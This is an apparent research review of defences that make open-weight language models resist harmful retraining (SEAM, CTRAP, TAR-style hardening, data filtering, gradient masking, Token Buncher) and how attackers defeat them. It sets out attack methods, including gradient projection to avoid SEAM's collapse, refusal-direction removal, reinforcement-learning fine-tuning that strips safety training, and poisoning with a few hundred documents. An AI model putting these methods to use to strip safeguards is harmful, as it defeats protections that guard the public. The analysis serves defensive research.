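The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. A government could use a similar classifier to pick out members of a persecuted group. With the original texts, even a randomly initialised model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training could add almost nothing. The researchers therefore replaced every pronoun with "they"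 or "their".

After 50,000 cycles of hardening, the researchers gave the attacker 50 attempts on each training set, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze, and counted only the best attempt. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of data. At every data size, the best attack on the hardened model did about as well as training a model from random weights. The attacks simulated during hardening lasted only 16 steps, while the real ones ran for up to 1,000. An older technique that removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning had no apparent effect on the attacker.

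The model also remained good at identifying professions, but MLAC had trained it on that task, so the comparison favours it. The result may also not carry over to large models, which is a more serious concern. Little of the knowledge in a modern language model bears on the gender of a person in a biography, so MLAC could make that label hard to learn without losing much else. A dangerous ability in a large model probably overlaps far more with the permitted ones. The same kind of objective also failed on Llama 3 in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues.

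### Setting harmful and harmless learning against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) that earlier defences fail because an attacker can still use the gradient on harmful data to reduce the harmful loss. They assume the attacker will follow this gradient, so they designed their method, SEAM, to make following it ruin the model.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, and g_b the gradient on ordinary instructions with good answers. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity of the two:

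L_sd(θ) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖).

This equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are g_a = (3, 4) for the harmful loss and g_b = (4, 3) for the harmless loss. The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4) = (−0.03, −0.04). To a first approximation, each loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with this step. The harmful loss falls by 0.25 and the harmless loss by 0.24, so the attack also slightly improves the model's ordinary abilities.

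Now suppose SEAM has changed the model so that g_b = (−4, −3), which makes the cosine −0.96. The same step still reduces the harmful loss by 0.25, but it raises the harmless loss by 0.24, and hundreds of such steps wreck the model.

SEAM's full objective has two more parts:

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd.

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to change the weights more and damages the model more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turned out to preserve its general ability. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Calculating the exact gradient of L_sd would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so they estimate it by moving the weights a tiny distance and measuring how g_a and g_b change.

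### What SEAM achieved

For the main test, Wang and colleagues hardened the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. They then attacked it with 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps, and repeated each attack 20 times with different random seeds. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful prompts. General ability is the average score on four standard tests. Before any attack, it was 51.6% for the ordinary model and 50.8% for the hardened one.

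| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary | General ability, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Gentle attacks left the SEAM model largely harmless and still useful. At the two highest learning rates it collapsed and answered in strings of short words and punctuation. The cosine term caused the collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut its weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴ produced a model that scored 67.5 for harmfulness and 47.3 for general ability, nearly what an attacker gets from an ordinary model.

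In these tests, lawful users could fine-tune the SEAM model almost as well as the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, the SEAM model scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 17.3% on school mathematics, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the ordinary model. Hardening did more harm to some newer models. For example, it reduced the general ability score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 61.5% to 55.2%.

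Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness ends above 10% and general ability above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions, but three in their further tests did:

- On Llama 2, an attack with kinds of harm that the hardening had left out reached 11.7% harmfulness with 49.7% general ability.
- On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, an attack reached 17.5% and 40.4%.
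- On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one reached 12.6% and 35.5%.

The unprotected models scored between 27% and 78% for harmfulness under the same attacks, so SEAM still made a large difference. But these were standard attacks, none of them designed to defeat SEAM, and even against them the attacker's dilemma did not always hold.

### Avoiding the collapse

The two-weight example also suggests a way around the trap. The attacker can compute both g_a and g_b and remove from each step the part that would change the harmless loss. With g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −3), this reduces g_a to (−0.84, 1.12). A step along this vector at the same learning rate leaves the harmless loss unchanged, to a first approximation, and lowers the harmful loss by 0.0196. That is 8% of the original reduction, so the attacker needs about 13 times as many steps, each of which takes more computation.

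In general, the attacker keeps a share of progress equal to 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two gradients. If SEAM achieved a cosine of only −0.5, the attacker would keep 75%. Wang and colleagues show that the gradients lie more than 90 degrees apart in a two-dimensional projection, but this does not establish the size of the cosine. The gradients also change during training, so the calculation cannot predict how a real attack would end. It does show that opposed gradients slow a careful attacker by a finite factor unless they are almost perfectly opposed.

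Some of the SEAM paper's tests come close to this strategy. One added ordinary instruction data to the attacker's loss. As the weight on that data rose from 0 to 0.2, the largest value tested, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and general ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both changes favour the attacker. In another test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest ordinary. The SEAM model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, against 76.6% for the ordinary model, while the SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8%. It resisted that attack but did not collapse, so the attacker could have kept training it.

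Other attempts failed. Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the trap by training the gradients back into agreement during the attack, but the model still collapsed at higher learning rates. Very slow training came closer to working. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model scored 9.9% on harmfulness and 39.2% on general ability after 12,500 steps, but it had collapsed by 50,000. An attacker who saves copies during training can pick the best one. The paper leaves open whether the method withstands attacks that pursue one harmful task while protecting general ability, and how it affects very large models.

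An attacker can also remove a model's refusals without using gradients. One known technique finds the direction in the model's hidden states associated with refusal and removes it from the weights by direct calculation. It succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts against SEAM and 99% against ordinary Llama 2, because it does nothing that triggers SEAM's collapse. Adding training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently confirmed the weakness in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

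SEAM leaves a further gap for the MIRI draft. Its definition of harmless subjects includes mathematics and programming, and it is designed to keep the model trainable on them. A state that wanted to make a model better at AI research would have no reason to do the kind of training that triggers the trap.

### A model that learns to output "error"

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, also aim for collapse but simulate the attack, as TAR does. They argue that erasing selected knowledge cannot work for long, because a model that keeps its general ability to learn will soon relearn the harmful material, so the collapse has to destroy that ability. In their tests, two unlearning methods had lost their advantage after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning.

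CTRAP looks for weights that minimise

L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harmful(θ)).

The first term is ordinary training to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The expression in the second bracket is the model's weights after one harmful training step of size α. L_collapse is low if the model with those weights predicts the word "error" at every position in an ordinary conversation. The model therefore works normally with its current weights but is close to breaking if an attacker trains it to be harmful.

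After fine-tuning with 500 harmful examples, 65.5% of the unprotected 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's exchanges were harmful, compared with 11.3% for the version hardened with CTRAP. With 100 examples, the figures were 7.1% and 2.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the hardened model's accuracy was on average within a percentage point of the unprotected model's. Hardening took 2.8 times as long as normal safety training.

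Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on behalf of customers. Such a company chooses the learning rate and can stop after 500 examples, but someone who has the weights has no such limits. To test that case, Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on 9,000 harmful examples in three passes, a total of 3,375 steps, at learning rates up to ten times the one in the CTRAP paper. The six defences they tested included CTRAP and SDD, another collapse method, which trains a model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text.

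On a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, the strongest attack raised the harmfulness of the CTRAP version from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a real loss that still leaves the attacker with a working model. On Llama 3.1, all six protected models ended with a harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. Each attack used a single random seed, and the experiments did not test SEAM. A trap trained on one simulated step of retraining can apparently fail to trigger over thousands of real steps, which makes CTRAP hard to recommend for open weights.

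### What a ruined copy costs a state

Even if a future method made models collapse reliably under most attacks, a state that downloaded the weights could copy the file as often as it liked. If a retraining attempt ruined one copy, the state could try again on another with different settings. It would lose only the computing power and working time spent on the failed attempt.

Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to repair. They trained one on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, which took 50 times as much computation as the attack, and its general ability score rose from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. This would hinder an attacker who has kept no clean copy of the model, but a state would have kept one and so would have no reason to repair the collapsed model.

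If opening a tamper-proof enclosure destroys the chip inside, the state loses hardware that costs about $30,000 at the prices in the MIRI draft and, unlike a model, can't be replaced by copying a file. Inspectors could also notice that the chip was missing, while nobody outside would see that a file had been ruined.

The best reply is that free copies don't help an attacker if every copy fails when retrained. The attacker must still pay for each attempt, so the total cost depends on how many attempts are needed. This fits the definition by Henderson and colleagues, who count the range of procedures an attacker can try as part of the attacker's budget. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is c/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

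Retraining attacks would have to succeed very rarely for this defence to work, because a state could make so many of them. The main attack on SEAM used 1,000 examples. At an assumed 256 tokens each, and with the usual six operations per parameter per token, one attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could in principle do in about a second. A state could make nearly a million attempts before their total reached 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold. On a model 100 times as large, it could make about 9,000. The draft also has no explicit rule for adding up separate runs, so the attempts might never count towards the threshold.

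The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Engineers learn from failed attempts. They can watch the model's general ability during a run, stop when it starts to fall and return to an earlier copy. They can also search for a method on a small model with the same protection and then apply it to a large one.

The reply is stronger when a single attempt takes a lot of compute. If adding a new ability took 10²¹ FLOP, ten full attempts would reach the reporting threshold. But at high learning rates, a model protected with SEAM collapses within a few hundred steps, so the state could stop a failed attempt long before using that much compute. A failed attempt would use nearly the full amount only if the model appeared to train normally for most of the run and broke near the end, and none of these methods trains a model to do that.

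Collapse may be more useful where the attacker never holds the weights, which is the case CTRAP was built for. A customer of a fine-tuning service pays for each attempt, and the company can see the ruined models and close the account. With open weights, a state loses almost nothing when a model collapses, because it can start again from another copy. The protection then depends only on how hard it is to find an attack that avoids the collapse.

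## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

TAR, SEAM and CTRAP all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to stop an attacker from accessing it. A developer can instead keep that material out of the training data. The attacker then has nothing to recover and must teach the model the subject using outside material.

### Why unlearning often only conceals

Most unlearning methods train a finished model on two sets of text at once. They raise the prediction loss or scramble the hidden states on the dangerous set, and continue ordinary training on the harmless set so that the model stays useful. Developers like the approach because it takes little compute and works on a model they already have.

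The best evidence that models retain dangerous knowledge after unlearning is that attacks can recover it without supplying any of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught a model virology, so it must have retained that knowledge. Editing particular directions in the model's activations also brought the knowledge back.

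O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing with circuit breaking applied to a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an honest user could remove it by accident.

Fewer than 100 training examples, if chosen for the purpose, are enough to reverse unlearning, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Developers of new methods often claim resistance to thousands of examples, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these figures shrink under independent testing. They think post-training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge.

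### Filtering the training data

For the study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific papers and worked instructions.

The web text alone came to about 410 million documents, too many to read carefully, so the first stage of the filter is a keyword search. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers on dangerous subjects, and the researchers kept the 6,178 terms that occur mainly in such papers. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. More than 90% of documents pass this stage.

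In the second stage, a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples estimates how likely each suspect document is to be dangerous. The researchers set the cut-off at about 1%, so the model rejects many documents that are probably harmless by its own estimate.

On one test set, the keyword search caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "strong" filter removes every document the search flags, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter does the same in the first part but uses both stages in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed text with other documents or repeats, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

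Training took about 3×10²² FLOP, and running both stages over all the data would add 0.83% to that. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any attack.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| Dangerous biology, without seeing the choices | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 |

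The two biology tests come from the benchmark used to test TAR, but O'Brien and colleagues first removed questions that a model can answer by guesswork. On the full benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models correctly answered almost a third of the questions without seeing the question text. In the second test, the model never sees the four choices together, and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability. Such shortcuts are less effective on that test, and the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from chance.

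Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's gain comes mostly from a single reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models better. Even the strong filter reduced general ability far less than hardening with TAR did.

However, these models were not strong. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in the full biology benchmark. On the multiple-choice test in the first row of the table, their unfiltered model gets 43%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gets 65%.

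### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about dangerous biology. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. Each run took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. The collection included papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so the attacker had close to ideal training data.

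The filtered models resisted throughout the attack, far longer than earlier post-training methods had. O'Brien and colleagues compared them directly with their own unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking. They left out TAR because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and because other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge.

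All four runs used the same learning rate, and changing the learning rate was one of the simple tricks that broke TAR. A filtered model is probably less exposed to such tricks, since nobody trained it to withstand a particular set of attacks. But four runs cannot rule out a better attack, as the researchers say. One method, which alters activations but not weights, raised the multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. It failed on the other biology test, so it may have taught the models how to guess rather than any biology.

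The researchers also tried adding false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, then mixed these versions into the data for the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and scores on several tests of dangerous biology went up.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

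Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped by keeping the model from using the abstract. But when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

The researchers reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project in which a model might compare hundreds of papers and plan the next experiment. But human experts search the literature better than novices do, and a model without background knowledge may have the same disadvantage as a novice. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

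Like better instructions or tools, documents in a prompt involve no training, so the draft treaty's limits on post-training would not apply to them.

### What a filter can and cannot remove

Filtering appears to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model but not to make it less willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour. The researchers suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise facts.

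Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a niche topic. They also mention that a filter proved ineffective in a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it. A model might also infer some dangerous facts from harmless text.

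A filter may also miss some dangerous documents. Missing even 2% of them could matter more for larger models, which tend to learn more from each document. Bengio and colleagues report that 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant unwanted behaviour in a model of any size. Planting such behaviour is much easier than teaching virology, so the result may not apply to dangerous knowledge, but it is a reason to doubt that a filter good enough for a small model will be good enough for a large one. The developer may discover the problem only at the end of training, and would then have to start again.

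### Removable modules

Filtering by document also discards harmless text, because a single dangerous paragraph is enough to exclude the whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead, which can keep the rest of the document but still depends on finding the dangerous parts.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on all the data and steering the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. During training, a mask determines which weights each piece of text can change. The method confined abilities to the chosen part of the network even when applied to only some of the relevant data.

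Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token. The developer reserves a few of both for the dangerous subject. Call their weights θ_forget and all the others θ_retain. Training then depends on the label of the text:

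- For text labelled dangerous, the program computes the gradient as usual but sets the part for θ_retain to zero. Only θ_forget changes.
- For text labelled harmless, the program switches θ_forget off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

At the end the developer sets θ_forget to zero and publishes what remains.

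This method handles unlabelled dangerous text better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have learned the dangerous subject, further text on it mostly changes those same weights, even if it is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Leakage into the remaining weights decreased as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

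In a second experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as an unprotected model did. They compared SGTM with two filters and with RMU, the unlearning method that had also done badly in the tests of TAR.

| Protection | Steps to relearn biology | Biology text needed (tokens) |
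|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter removing biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter removing biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was therefore no harder to undo than a strict filter, but it let the model keep more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed 5 to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, the later stages of relearning looked much like those of the model with the biology-only filter.

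There is little evidence for models as large as modern open-weight ones. The Wikipedia model is 27 times smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models, and the researchers measured how well it predicted biology articles but did not test it for dangerous skills.

SGTM also leaves the developer with two models, one with the dangerous module and one without. Shilov and colleagues see this as useful because trusted medical researchers could work with the complete version. Under a treaty, keeping both would be a liability, because anyone who obtained the deleted weights could put them back into the public model without any training, and a government could demand them from a developer on its territory.

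*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes another way to go beyond filtering, which alternates ordinary pre-training on filtered text with steps that raise the model's prediction loss on medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. The trade-off against general performance improved as the models grew. This would be a large gain if it is confirmed, but the result comes from the method's developers, and the first claims for TAR did not hold up under outside scrutiny.

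### What a state would have to put back

An attacker who trained a filtered model on all the text the filter removed would roughly be doing the training that the developer skipped. This sets a loose upper limit on the protection that filtering alone can give.

The Wikipedia experiment is consistent with this. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning it took 85 to 92 million biology tokens, around two thirds of the original amount. Including the other text mixed in, the attack used about 5% as many tokens as the original training run.

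Weapons biology makes up a small part of the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier to reject only documents it rated more likely dangerous than not, it removed 0.94% of the documents in the first part of training. If those documents were of average length, they held about 4.7 billion tokens, some 15 times as many as the researchers used in their attack. The attack may have failed partly because it restored so little of the missing material. Restoring all of it would take about 1% of the original training compute. For a model at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold.

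The true ceiling could be higher or lower than this estimate. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less well from fine-tuning than from pre-training, which would make the attack more expensive. Active suppression like Glarou and Jaggi's might also raise the ceiling. But a state would want only the useful part of the missing text and could choose better material than a web crawl provides, which would make the attack cheaper.

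O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of getting good data will be the main obstacle. They expect computing power to matter less, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little money. The biology benchmark and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and the researchers expect a collection of truly hazardous material to need more expertise. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, are less sure that data would be much of a bottleneck.

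The $200,000 cost of retraining could well be an obstacle for a lone attacker, but it is less than half the price of the 16 H100s that the draft lets a state keep undeclared. The papers in the experiment came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so a state would not need secret files to repeat the attack. Tse and colleagues' highest class of threat includes "well-resourced actors" with technical expertise, proprietary data and computing power comparable to a developer's. A government with a biological defence laboratory would presumably belong there, since its staff know which papers matter and may have unpublished results. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much faster the retraining would be with better material.

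Such a government also has the least to gain from a model that knows about weapons, because it employs weapons experts. Filtering helps most against groups that have neither the texts nor the experts. Developers therefore have good reason to filter, with or without a treaty, but filtering does little to restrain a cheating state.

Filtering is also practical only for subjects that lawful users can do without. Weapons biology comes close, although the filter also removed a lot of harmless science. Programming is harder to filter because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the coding skills customers pay for are also useful in cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues leave open whether any filter could separate attack from defence. The same difficulty applies to the AI research skills that matter for the MIRI draft. A developer could leave out machine learning papers, but they are public, and a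 state's engineers could add them to the prompt.

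## Blocking general improvement, and what it costs lawful users

Developers of protective methods usually test whether harmful retraining fails and whether ordinary retraining still works. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that their biology model could still improve at economics, and Wang and colleagues showed that theirs could still learn to classify film reviews. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) also require a defence to keep a model easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks.

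Protection that blocks specific harmful capabilities but leaves ordinary retraining easy suits a treaty about biological weapons. It doesn't suit MIRI's draft treaty, which a state could violate with training that looks just like lawful fine-tuning. A protection can't block that training without also blocking ordinary retraining, which would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

### A hospital, a software firm and a state

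Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical notes in a local language that the developer neglected. A software firm trains the same model as a coding agent, using reinforcement learning on programming tasks graded by automatic tests. A state runs the same training as the firm, then uses the resulting model for secret AI research.

The hospital's data are very different from the state's, so a protection could in principle allow the hospital's training and block the state's. But no protection inside the weights can distinguish the firm from the state. The result of training depends on the starting weights, the data, the settings and some random numbers, so two users who supply the same inputs get the same model, whatever they plan to do with it.

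The earlier definition of the cost of tampering makes this exact. Let ℓ be the firm's training run and let h be a level of skill at AI research. If harm(ℓ(M)) ≥ h and usefulness(ℓ(M)) ≥ u, then ℓ is one of the procedures over which the definition takes its minimum, so

C(M; h, u) ≤ cost(ℓ).

The state never has to pay more than a lawful firm to train the same ability into a model. A developer can make the state's training more expensive only by making the firm's more expensive too.

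The argument has one gap. AI research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results, so the firm might stop well short of h. A protection that allowed modest gains but strongly resisted large ones could then hinder the state without affecting the firm. But the methods tried so far either restrict training on particular subjects or slow all training, and do not distinguish small gains from large ones.

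### Making a whole subject hard to learn

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, in work on images, to block more than a single task. Its aim, "non-fine-tunable learning", is to make retraining the protected model in a restricted domain take at least as many resources as training a new model from scratch, the same standard as in task blocking. Like TAR, the method simulates attacks, and it alternates them with ordinary training on the permitted task. Each attack lasts 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size.

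In the main test, the researchers protected an image classifier with 53.9 million parameters that had learned to recognise ten simple kinds of picture. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. After 20 passes through the attacker's data, the unprotected model reached 84.8% accuracy, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the protected model reached 15.2%. Random guessing would score 10%. The protection reduced accuracy on the permitted task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

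That result depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With three other common optimisers, the attacker's accuracy was still rising late in training, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 passes. Two of the three ended at 78.8% and 75.6%, better than training from scratch. The third averaged 49.8%, but its results varied very widely between runs. The researchers estimated that the attacker needed about ten times as much training, 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four.

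SOPHON blocks fine-tuning in a restricted domain rather than in general. The developer has to choose the domain and collect examples of it, and can then choose how broadly to block it. One version uses labelled examples to suppress a single task, such as guessing a person's race from a photograph, while the model can still learn other tasks on the same photographs. The other version needs no labels and suppresses all classification of faces by pushing every prediction towards equal probabilities. Deng and colleagues describe this second version as more indiscriminate.

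Programming presents the same choice between a narrow and a broad block. A narrow block would have to name the coding tasks that lead to AI research, and nobody has such a list. A broad block would also stop lawful users such as the software firm. SOPHON's training objective covers only the restricted domain and the task the model already performs, so it does nothing to preserve the model's ability to learn something new and lawful, such as the hospital's language. Its results on a 54-million-parameter image classifier also may not carry over to a language model.

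### Resisting reinforcement learning

Most of the protections described so far defend against supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies answers for the model to imitate. A state that wanted a model to program better would more likely use reinforcement learning, which needs only tasks and a way to grade attempts.

Feng and colleagues compared how well the two methods make a model harmful. Both attackers had the same 4,000 unsafe questions and two H200 chips. The supervised attacker also had harmful answers to imitate, while the other had a small model that scored each reply for harmfulness. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column shows how often the model correctly answered questions about dangerous subjects that had been reworded to give the asker an openly malicious purpose.

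| Attack | Harmful replies | School mathematics | Dangerous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 22.75 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| Supervised, usual learning rate | 38.25 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

Supervised training at the usual rate seriously damaged the model's mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning made the model more harmful but left that ability almost unchanged. The reinforcement learning took about 50 minutes, and fewer than 100 steps were enough to get past most built-in safety training.

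The defence in *Token Buncher* exploits the way reinforcement learning compares answers. In one common algorithm, the model gives K answers to each question, and answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. The program then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the average reward and σ the standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. But if the model gives the same refusal four times, every reward equals the average, and the training has nothing to reinforce.

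Feng and colleagues therefore train the model to answer harmful questions with as little variation as possible. They measure variation by entropy, which TAR maximises on dangerous text for a different purpose. They prove that the gradient in reinforcement learning is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so cutting the entropy to a hundredth lowers this upper bound to a tenth.

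Minimising entropy on a fixed set of harmful questions did little. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful replies after an attack from 45% to only 40.5%, because the model still varied its answers to questions it had not seen during hardening. Feng and colleagues got better results by using reinforcement learning for the defence itself. They reward the model for low entropy on harmful questions and penalise it if its behaviour on harmless ones drifts from the original. They also add slight random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens on harmful questions. An attack that makes those tokens more likely also amplifies the noise, which turns the answers into gibberish.

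Across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and four algorithms, this method reduced the harmfulness score after attack by an average of 52.4%, compared with 2.7% for representation noising and 10.1% for CTRAP. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 0.3%.

*Token Buncher* assumes an attacker with enough computing power to fine-tune the model but not enough for full post-training or further pre-training. A cheating state may have enough for either, and this is the case that matters most for a treaty. The method also protects only against harmful questions. When Feng and colleagues trained an unprotected 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 1,000 steps, its accuracy rose steadily while its entropy fell. A software firm relies on the same process, and the method is designed to leave it intact.

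A developer could try to extend the idea to all programming questions, since the limit on the gradient holds whatever the reward is for. The model would then give nearly the same program every time someone asked, leaving reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. This would stop both the firm and the state, but perhaps not for long. Either could first fine-tune the model on varied examples of good code to restore the variety, then start reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues consider a similar two-stage attack with harmful answers, and suggest combining their method with a defence such as SEAM. That would not help here, because SEAM keeps models trainable on programming.

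### Slowing all retraining

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied a protection that slows every kind of retraining, harmful or not. They start from a standard result about how many steps training takes. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a well-behaved problem, the number of steps k that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

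k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1.

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ\* is the weights the attacker wants to reach, and L is a bound on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature makes large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to use a lower learning rate and take more steps.

A defender could try to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ\*, but pre-training already leaves a model close to good solutions for many tasks. Another option is to trap the model in a bad position, but such positions are rare in large networks, hard to find and fairly easy for training to escape. Rosati and colleagues therefore chose to increase the curvature, with an algorithm called SpecDef.

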